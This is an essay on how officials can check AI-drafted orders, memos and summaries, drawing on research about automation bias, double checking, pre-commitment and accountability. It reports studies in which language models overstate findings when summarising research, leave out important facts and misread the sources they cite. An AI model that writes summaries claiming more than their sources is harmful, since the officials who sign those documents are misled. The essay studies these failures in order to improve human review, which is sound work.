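| Method | Different person from the first typist | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 88% of errors found | 69% |
| Reading aloud | 60% | 40% |

Double entry took 74.8 hours and reading aloud took 57.9. When a new person did the checking, retyping the forms took 29% more time than reading aloud but found almost 50% more errors. This may be partly because a typist has to look at every field, while someone listening to a long run of correct entries can lose focus. The result also shows how much a new person helps, because the original typist may misread the same handwriting the same way twice, and the computer then finds no difference.

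Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and assigned 412 students to look for them. Double entry was again the most accurate method. Reading aloud with a partner was often substantially less accurate than reading aloud alone. When the two versions in double entry differed, students sometimes introduced new errors by making them match each other but not the original sheet. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes double entry in this form, with an independent third person who settles the differences.

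Typing is a simple task with one right answer. Systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question, require more judgment. Reviewers read thousands of abstracts and discard the irrelevant ones. If they discard a relevant study by mistake, later readers can't see that it's missing. Gartlehner and colleagues had 280 people make 24,942 such decisions in a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. Two people screening independently missed only 3%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. That is close to the 2% they would have missed if their mistakes had been completely independent.

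Experienced reviewers gain less from a colleague. In a project with 30,000 search results, Stoll, Izadi and colleagues found that a second person added between 4% and 12% to the number of eligible studies, depending on the stage and the procedure (*The value of a second reviewer for study selection in systematic reviews*, 2019). The share of eligible studies missed by using one screener varies widely between projects. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues collected the existing comparisons and found a median of 5%, with a range from 0 to 58% (*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, 2019). Missing a study doesn't always change a review's conclusions, because the study may agree with the others. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one project in which relying on a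 single screener left the conclusions unchanged and another in which it changed them substantially in three cases out of six.

Having two people screen abstracts takes about two and a half times as long as having one, presumably because they also have to settle their disagreements. Part of that time is unnecessary. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* examined 24 reviews in which letting one person discard any abstract would have lost 8.6% of the eligible studies on average. If one person could discard only the abstracts that failed on at least two criteria, the loss fell to 1.2%. Some criteria, such as whether the patients were the right age, did not need a second reader. An office could likewise have one person confirm that each cited statute exists and use two for judgments such as whether a study supports the claim.

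### Arranging the layers for an AI draft

Suppose a language model drafts an order that sets out how a ministry will pay grants to schools. In the usual chain, three officials read the order one after another and ask whether it looks right. They would do better to divide the questions, the only arrangement of the two that would have helped at Citibank. One official could work out from the statute which schools qualify before seeing the draft, then compare that list with the draft's. Another could take five schools of different sizes and calculate what the order would pay each. The third could add up the total and compare it with the budget. If the model wrote "per school" where the minister wanted "per pupil", all three might miss the mistake when reading, but the official who calculated the payments would see that a village school with 40 pupils would receive as much as a city school with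 1,500.

The evidence for hiding earlier verdicts is weaker, since Cymek's pairs did about equally well whether or not the verdicts were hidden. But hiding them takes almost no extra time or effort if the officials work at the same time on clean copies, and it is a sensible default given the evidence that people are less careful when they follow a good colleague or a good machine. Two people may then report the same error, and somebody has to merge their corrections. The results from Barchard's students suggest giving this job to someone who goes back to the sources, because two reviewers who disagree about a figure can easily settle on one that both find plausible.

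The office should also record what each person found and tell them afterwards what they missed. Cymek's pairs outperformed individuals under this arrangement. The office can't do this if it records only initials, because a reviewer who found nothing leaves the same initials as one who never looked. Planted errors would help tell the two apart.

If two people answer the same question on separate copies, their records also give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Say one official finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second official found half of the errors on the first one's list, so the second's detection rate is about 50%, and the 10 errors they found are about half of the total. The general formula is

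estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

which gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the two found 16 different errors, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the officials worked separately and that their misses are independent. If both share a blind spot, it will be too low, because it can't count errors that neither of them was able to recognise.

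## Making reviewers answer for the result or decide first: from cockpit simulators to AI drafts

In Cymek's experiments with pairs, people kept up their effort when they expected feedback on their own performance. This suggests that reviewers check more carefully if they have to answer for what they miss. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s on people who flew simulated aircraft with an automated aid. Researchers later tried paying reviewers for accuracy and interrupting them with questions. Others tried pre-commitment, in which people record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

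### Students and pilots with an automated aid

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

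Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a false prompt for another six. The students could therefore make both of the errors that automation bias produces, errors of omission (missing a problem the aid did not report) and errors of commission (following a false prompt despite better information).

Skitka, in *Automation*, reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false prompts. The aid still helped on balance, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to about 84. If people kept behaving this way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it failed on roughly one event in five.

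The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, but they still followed it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance by what people do, separately from how much they trust a system. A reviewer who tells colleagues that chatbots make things up may still approve what a chatbot wrote. In Skitka's data, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

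In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick therefore tried to restore responsibility by telling some students beforehand that they would have to justify their performance. Students made fewer of these errors if they had to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The choice of measure matters in an office too, because an aide who is accountable only for how quickly drafts go out has little reason to open the sources.

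The same research group also had professional pilots fly simulated routes, but telling them that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it against other instruments more often and make fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's questions may have added little. The link between feeling accountable and checking more is only a correlation. Careful pilots may do both, in which case an employer could not get the same result by talking about accountability.

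The pilots' own accounts of their checking were unreliable. On one simulated flight, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all of them shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. Afterwards, they said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Some also remembered seeing other signs of trouble that had never appeared. Reviewers who are asked whether they compared a figure with its source may likewise give a sincere but wrong answer.

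Simply telling people to check achieved little. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka told one group in training that they could verify the aid's prompts and another that they must. A third group learned how people come to rely too much on such aids and what errors result. Half of the students across all groups also saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt. Neither the word nor the order to verify had any effect. The third group followed 2.6 of the six false prompts on average, compared with 3.8 in the group told they could verify. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

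Many offices rely on a similar line at the top of an AI draft, asking the reader to check it for accuracy. Spending ten minutes showing readers real examples of invented quotations and misread statutes would probably help more. But even the best-trained students followed over 40% of the false prompts, and their training didn't help them notice what the aid left out.

### When having to justify a judgment improves it

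Expecting to justify a decision improves people's thinking only under some conditions. Wilkins cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in the 1980s in which accountability reduced some biases and led to more complex reasoning. In other experiments it had no effect or made judgment worse. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how they reached the judgment rather than in a specific outcome.

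The timing matters because people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend what they did. An aide who learns on Monday that somebody will question the draft on Thursday can still check the sources. If the questions come after the minister has quoted the draft in parliament, admitting a mistake is harder, and the aide can argue instead that the figure was defensible or that the department's software produced it.

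People who know what the audience thinks can just agree with it. A reviewer who knows that the minister wants the subsidy approved will be tempted to examine the case against it more harshly than the case for it. If people are judged only by the outcome, they may be punished for bad luck or rewarded for good luck. A reviewer who checked nothing looks fine if the draft happened to be right, so an office that asks questions only after a scandal never learns about the unchecked drafts that caused no trouble. Criminal penalties for certifying false accounts likewise miss executives who didn't check accounts that happened to be right, although executives at least know about the penalties before they sign.

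Accountability can also make people give weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they might have to defend ignoring them. A nervous reviewer of a forty-page draft could spend hours on commas and harmless wording. It helps if the person questioning the reviewer focuses on a few specified judgments.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, proposes something close to this for AI-assisted work. Institutions would pick the decisions for which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer challenges and correct mistakes. Ye's example is a scientist who sends a journal an AI-written objection to someone else's paper. Ye considers this acceptable if the scientist has assessed the objection and can defend it. This is a position paper, so there is no evidence yet that such checkpoints catch errors. The proposal does address a problem Cummings raised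 about military software in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that a computer aid can weaken its users' sense of responsibility for a decision.

A ministry could meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions with little effort. Before an aide starts reviewing an AI draft, the office tells them that an official from another unit, who has no stake in the recommendation, will choose two claims and ask how the aide verified each one. The conversation takes ten minutes. The aide does not know which claims will come up, so the safest preparation is to check the important ones and keep the page references.

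A pledge would take even less effort, but the evidence that once seemed to support it has been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. In one of their experiments, a car insurer's customers supposedly admitted to driving about 10% more miles when they signed first. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments with almost 5,800 people and found no effect. In 2021 three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurer's data. The recorded mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, whereas real drivers cluster around ordinary distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper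 that September.

An office therefore has no reason to expect a benefit from moving its "I have reviewed this draft" box to the top of the form. The experiments compared two positions for a signature, so they don't show that signing is useless. They also measured lying rather than careless checking.

### Paying for accuracy and making corrections harder

The flight simulator studies tested reactions to prompts and gauges. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026) tested a task closer to checking figures in a draft. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language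 models had made with such tables. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong answer.

Half of the participants heard that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of their £1.95. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but it was a weak incentive, since an average participant could expect to gain only 7.5 pence from it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when verification was more worthwhile to them, so a larger reward might have worked. But some errors would probably have remained whatever the bonus, because a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant accounting rule won't see the mistake even after checking the table again. Participants were right 82% of the time when the AI had garbled a number, 77% when it had taken a number from the wrong year or category, and only 31%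 when they needed to understand the accounting rules to see the mistake.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Some people could reject a figure with a click, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures. They let more wrong ones through, which the study's summary presents as a harmful effect of the extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for differences between participants.

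Whether reviewers should have to type corrections therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss an error or to question something correct. For a signer, a wrong figure in a published regulation usually does more harm than spending ten minutes confirming a correct one, so reviewers should be able to flag a sentence without having to rewrite it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones the first group flags, though they did not test this. An office could do the same by having reviewers flag sentences with a comment button and a colleague go through the comments.

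Early experience with the AI made no difference either. The AI's first three answers were all right for some participants and all wrong for others, but both groups did equally well on the other seven. People who failed to notice the three errors had no reason to become suspicious.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants filled in a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more of the wrong answers and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so making an enthusiast more sceptical might not make them more accurate. But a team that chose an AI tool because its members liked it is probably not the best team to review the tool's drafts, and at least one reviewer should come from outside that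 team.

Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave more than 1,300 Greek teachers identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed either to an AI or to another teacher. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI, and the remaining unfairness was 22% larger, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. These results are discouraging for offices that label AI drafts in the hope of more careful review.

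### Questions that interrupt the reviewer

Software can also make reviewers stop and think before they continue, using what designers call a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such interruptions on 214 people who reviewed AI-written texts of up to about 650 words, including a persuasive essay, a news summary and a set of council minutes. For each of five tasks, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and the resulting draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

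After a first look at the plan, one group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, which showed whether they had noticed the error.

People who had examined an assumption accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who had answered the what-if question accepted the most. Only this difference in overreliance was too large to put down to chance, so neither question did reliably better than a plain button. According to the paper's summary, the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. That is accurate as a ranking, but it could give the impression that the question did reliably better than no question.

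A second analysis makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for the task and participants' traits, Ghosh and colleagues report that the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with the button. They describe this as consistent with the simple comparison, although in that comparison the group given the question did better. The adjusted analysis also reverses the order of the tasks, so drafts with errors look easier to judge than drafts without them. The statistical model may have been set to predict inaccurate feedback, which would explain both reversals. If so, the question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback; otherwise it lowered them. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor grounds for adding such a question to a review form.

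Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, even though the people who answered it accepted more faulty drafts. An office that chooses its review form based on staff preference could easily pick the less effective one.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Pre-commitment works earlier in the review, by having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists have long compared people's answers before and after advice to measure how strongly it influences them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a final answer and a new confidence rating. Because every participant decided first, the study can't show whether deciding first helps.

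People who see the AI's answer first probably rely less on their own judgment. Participants in a hiring experiment showed little bias when they chose between candidates on their own, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When they saw recommendations from a severely biased AI, they followed them around 90% of the time. Most of them could evidently judge the candidates fairly, but their judgment hardly affected the outcome once they saw a recommendation. If they had written down their own choice first, they would at least have had two answers to compare.

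More direct evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. One version of the software made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, these versions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the software showed a suggestion and an explanation straight away. People also liked the more effective versions less, which is a serious drawback because busy officials could skip such a procedure without anyone noticing.

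An experiment with professionals also found a drawback to deciding first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They did not take longer overall. The study is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that people who decide first may rely too much on their own first impression instead of relying too much on the AI.

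That exchange is a bad one when the AI is better than the reviewer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting the rest. Reviewers who stuck to their first answers would have given up much of that gain.

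Hiding the AI's answer altogether has the same drawback. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. When the AI was right, people who saw its two most likely answers scored 17 percentage points higher than people with no help. When it was wrong, they did not score significantly higher. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers and showed no such sign of overreliance. But when the AI was right, this group scored 25 percentage points lower than the people who saw its answers, and also lower than the people with no help.

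Showing the AI's evidence without its conclusion has worked better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. When the AI's verdict was correct, those who saw only the evidence it had found, alongside search results, were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without the AI's help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without its help. No other kind of help had both effects. An aide could apply this by giving a signer two pages of key figures and sources first, and the AI's recommendation only after the signer has noted a view.

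### What a signer could write down first

A signer can pre-commit without drafting a rival report, simply by writing down the conclusion they expect and three points the text must cover. Suppose a language model has drafted a 40-page report on whether to close a ferry route to an island. Before opening it, the minister writes that she expects it to recommend fewer sailings, and that it must cover the cost per passenger, the ministry's legal duties to the islanders, and how patients would get to hospital. The draft recommends closure and covers the cost and the law in detail, but never mentions patients.

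Without the list, she might well have read 40 fluent pages without noticing the gap. The method is attractive for AI drafts mainly because it can expose omissions, the errors that Skitka's training failed to reduce. But no experiment has tested such a list on a long AI-drafted report, and a list can only expose omissions that its writer foresaw. A minister who is new to transport could ask somebody who knows the island to write the three points, as long as that person has not read the draft either.

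The expected conclusion needs more care. Suppose a minister has to approve or reject 100 applications in a year. The AI's recommendation is right in 90 of them, the minister's first answer is right in 70, and their mistakes are independent.

| | AI draft right | AI draft wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's first answer right | 63 | 7 |
| Minister's first answer wrong | 27 | 3 |

The minister's first answer and the draft disagree in 34 cases, including seven of the ten in which the draft's recommendation is bad. If someone checks the sources in those 34 cases and always finds the right answer, 97 of the 100 decisions will be correct. If the minister always sticks with the first answer instead, only 70 will be correct, compared with 90 if the minister signs every draft unread. The minister should therefore have someone check the sources whenever the two disagree, and should expect the draft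 to be right in about four of every five such cases.

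## Summaries of long documents: a test of 4,900 AI-written summaries

Many leaders who sign off on long reports read only a summary, or a decision memo that sets out the options and recommends one. If nobody has compared that shorter document with the full text, any errors in it reach them unchecked. Language models now write many such summaries. The largest study of how faithfully they report research found that most of the models it tested produced summaries that claimed more than the original did.

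### How a finding grows in a summary

Suppose a health ministry receives a 200-page review of research that contains this passage: "In the winter of 2021, weekly nurse visits reduced emergency admissions by 20% among people over 75 who had just left hospital. Few family doctors were making home visits at the time, so the effect may be smaller in a normal winter." An AI model summarises the passage for the minister as "Weekly nurse visits reduce emergency admissions among older people by 20%."

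The figure is correct and the source is real, but the summary omits the population, the past tense and the caveat. Suppose the visits cost £500 per person each winter and an emergency admission costs £4,000.

| Who gets visits | Admissions per person without visits | Reduction | Saving per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 75 | 0.1 | 20% | £80 |
| People over 75 just out of hospital | 0.8 | 20% | £640 |
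| The same people, if the effect halves in a normal winter | 0.8 | 10% | £320 |

A minister who reads only the summary might offer visits to everyone over 75 and lose £420 on each of them. If she knew which patients the study covered, she would limit the visits to people leaving hospital. If she also knew what was unusual about 2021, she would probably pay for another trial first.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes of this kind. They had ten models summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and had some of the models also summarise 100 full medical articles. They repeated the task with different prompts and settings, which produced 4,900 summaries in total. They counted a text's conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or other limit ("parental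 warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its original. A third coder classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from an AI, and mostly agreed with the first two.

The best-known result compares AI summaries of 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries, with a margin of error from 3.06 to 7.70. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice the share. The figure also comes from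 only 600 of the 4,900 summaries, all by versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek.

A broader conclusion can still be correct. One summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about weight-loss surgery, a change that would hardly mislead anyone. A more worrying summary called dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original had found that two doses of the drug controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge which of the broader claims the evidence supported, so their figures show how often models changed the scope of a finding, which happened more often than models misled anyone.

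They also tested whether asking for accuracy helps. One prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and across the models this nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The table shows the results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had a broad conclusion.

| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
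| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. Claude was the exception, since none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts and the request seems to have helped it slightly. Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to zero helped more than the prompt did, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. An office can't tell from these results how its own model will respond to an instruction to be accurate, but it could find out by having the model summarize fifty old reports with and without the instruction.

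### Newer models and specialist readers

All ten of those models are now old, but later models may not have improved, since in 2025 most of the newer ones overgeneralised more than their predecessors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material that included very long texts, science news and European laws. People who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but rated GPT and Claude higher than the humans for coherence. The human summaries were still more informative after the models were asked to correct their own work.

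Those gaps are modest, and the raters were paid members of the public, who may not know which details matter in a European law. Faithfulness ratings also don't show how often the models still broaden a finding. But the combination is awkward for a signer, because a busy reader can judge coherence, but not faithfulness, without opening the source.

Specialists find the difference harder to see. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors each summarised the research on one clinical question, and three AI systems did the same. The doctors then scored summaries on questions they had not written about, without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, where chance would give 12 or 13, and identified the human author 64% of the time. Summaries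 from the best AI system, which used Anthropic's Sonnet, scored 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, compared with 9.14 for the doctors' summaries. For usefulness, the scores were 7.34 and 8.14, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. With so few ratings, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In their comments, the doctors valued details that a colleague would need to act, such as doses.

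Human summaries have errors too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. They rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases. One AI error would be easy to miss in a decision memo. According to the summary, a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. The doctor had actually raised it because the patient tolerated the drug well. The doctor had not yet repeated the test that would show whether the condition was worse.

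### Why omissions are harder to notice

A reader can question an invented statement because it appears in the text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations, described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Anyone who knows the consultation was by phone can see the error. But if a note leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, every sentence in it may still be true, so the reader may see nothing to question.

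Omissions also seem to be more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. The gap was smaller in an older test of GPT-4 on emergency department records, where 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

Fox and colleagues measured how much harder it is for an AI reviewer to detect omissions than other errors. They started with accurate notes, removed a fact from some and added or altered one in others, and had AI models score each flawed note and its accurate original against the transcript. Depending on the setup, the reviewer gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Random guessing would score 50%. A small model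 in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) showed the same weakness when it reviewed lists of acceptable answers. It caught 71% of the wrong entries researchers had added, but only 10% of the correct ones they had deleted.

People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors. But doctors know what a medical note should contain, while a minister who asked for a summary may not know the subject. The experiment is good evidence for giving summaries to a reviewer who knows the field, but weaker evidence that the signer would notice an omission.

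### The slides on the Columbia foam strike

A summary can mislead even when it includes the crucial fact. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessed whether the shuttle could return safely and presented their analysis to NASA in slides from Boeing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

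The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, but a manager could easily take the title to mean that the damage estimate erred on the safe side. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests. By that estimate, the debris was 640 times larger than anything the engineers had used to calibrate their model, though later analysis put the ratio at 400. Tufte suggested a title saying that the data showed the models were irrelevant. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant test result to damage that would kill everyone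 on board.

The analysis got shorter still as it moved up the hierarchy. The engineers had shortened their briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. The team managing the mission then spent three minutes on the subject. The board observed that explanations and supporting evidence tend to drop out at each level of a hierarchy, and said it was easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

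A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. According to the part of the board's report published by Spaceflight Now, shuttle managers had told one another that the strike posed no safety issue before any analysis began. They also turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing. But the slide shows why checking a summary sentence by sentence is not enough. Its last line contained the figures, and a reviewer would have had to ask whether the title still made sense in light of them. A reviewer of an AI-written memo could likewise ask whether the recommendation at the top makes sense given the assumptions at the bottom.

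### What government trials measured

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, had an AI model and ten of its staff summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know that AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% on an internal scoring system and the AI summaries 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The model did especially badly at finding references to ASIC in a long document. The test covered only five submissions, as Asia Financial's *Humans defeat AI models in document summary test* notes, and ASIC had built its tool on Llama 2, a model already weak for its time. ASIC shelved the tool after the pilot, according to FST's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*. The 47% score does not show how well current models summarise,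 but any department could use the same method of scoring AI and staff summaries blind.

Later trials have relied much more on users' opinions. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and asked them to keep a diary for a week. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysed diaries from 300 people and found that 72% were satisfied with the tool. When asked whether they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes and 43% said no. But someone who never compared a summary with its source would also say no, and the question didn't cover what the summaries had left out.

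The department knew that self-reports might be biased, so it also watched 11 people do short tasks and had an analyst score the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes and scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others took about 42 minutes and scored 2.5. But slides made with Copilot scored only 1.5 for accuracy, while those made without it scored 5. The sample is far too small to generalise from, and the department treats the results only as a supplement, but they are still better evidence about accuracy than the 300 diaries.

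The Australian Treasury (2025) also asked staff to rate how Copilot affected the quality of their work, and their experience fell short of their expectations before the trial. Ratings are more informative when the raters have to open the source first. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), staff at a London public hospital reviewed each patient's data before scoring a summary, and gave no negative scores on any of the main criteria. However, the researchers work for the company that makes the product and included no human-written summaries for comparison.

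### Comparing a summary with its source

If each sentence of the summary had linked to the passage it came from, a reader could have found the error about nurse visits within a minute, because the population and the caveat are right next to the 20% figure. At half a minute per link, checking a 40-sentence memo takes 20 minutes, while reading the 200-page review would take hours. Somebody has to open the links, though, because a model can misread a source that it cites correctly. The AI systems in Lozano and colleagues' study cited their sources, but the doctors still deducted points when the systems misinterpreted them. The link should also open the original passage instead of an AI's explanation of it. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people did best when they saw the evidence without an AI verdict.

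Links can't reveal what a summary omits, because there is no sentence to attach a link to. Lin and colleagues built a tool that finds omissions by starting from the source. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. The tool ranks the sentences in a new record, checks whether the AI's summary covers the top 100, and lists the ones that are missing. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked gaps for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 important omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model to judge importance. The tool took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary.

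That number is striking beside the 46 omissions that clinicians flagged in 147 summaries, about one for every three summaries. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the records, models and definitions differed. Readers may overlook most omissions until somebody points them out, or they may readily agree that a sentence belongs in a summary when they see it on its own. The test doesn't give a detection rate, because the clinicians did not look for every omission. A ministry with years of human-written briefings could train a similar tool, but the tool would also learn to ignore whatever past officials habitually left out.

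A rule can make it harder to drop caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers have their software automatically instruct models to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. A past-tense rule would have changed "reduce" to "reduced" in the nurse example, but the minister could still have thought that the study covered all older people. Requiring four entries after every finding would be more useful: whom the researchers studied, when, compared with what, and the main limitation. An empty entry is easier to notice than a missing caveat. The entries would make the memo longer, and a signer who sees forty limitations may stop reading them, so the rule should probably apply only to findings that support the recommendation.

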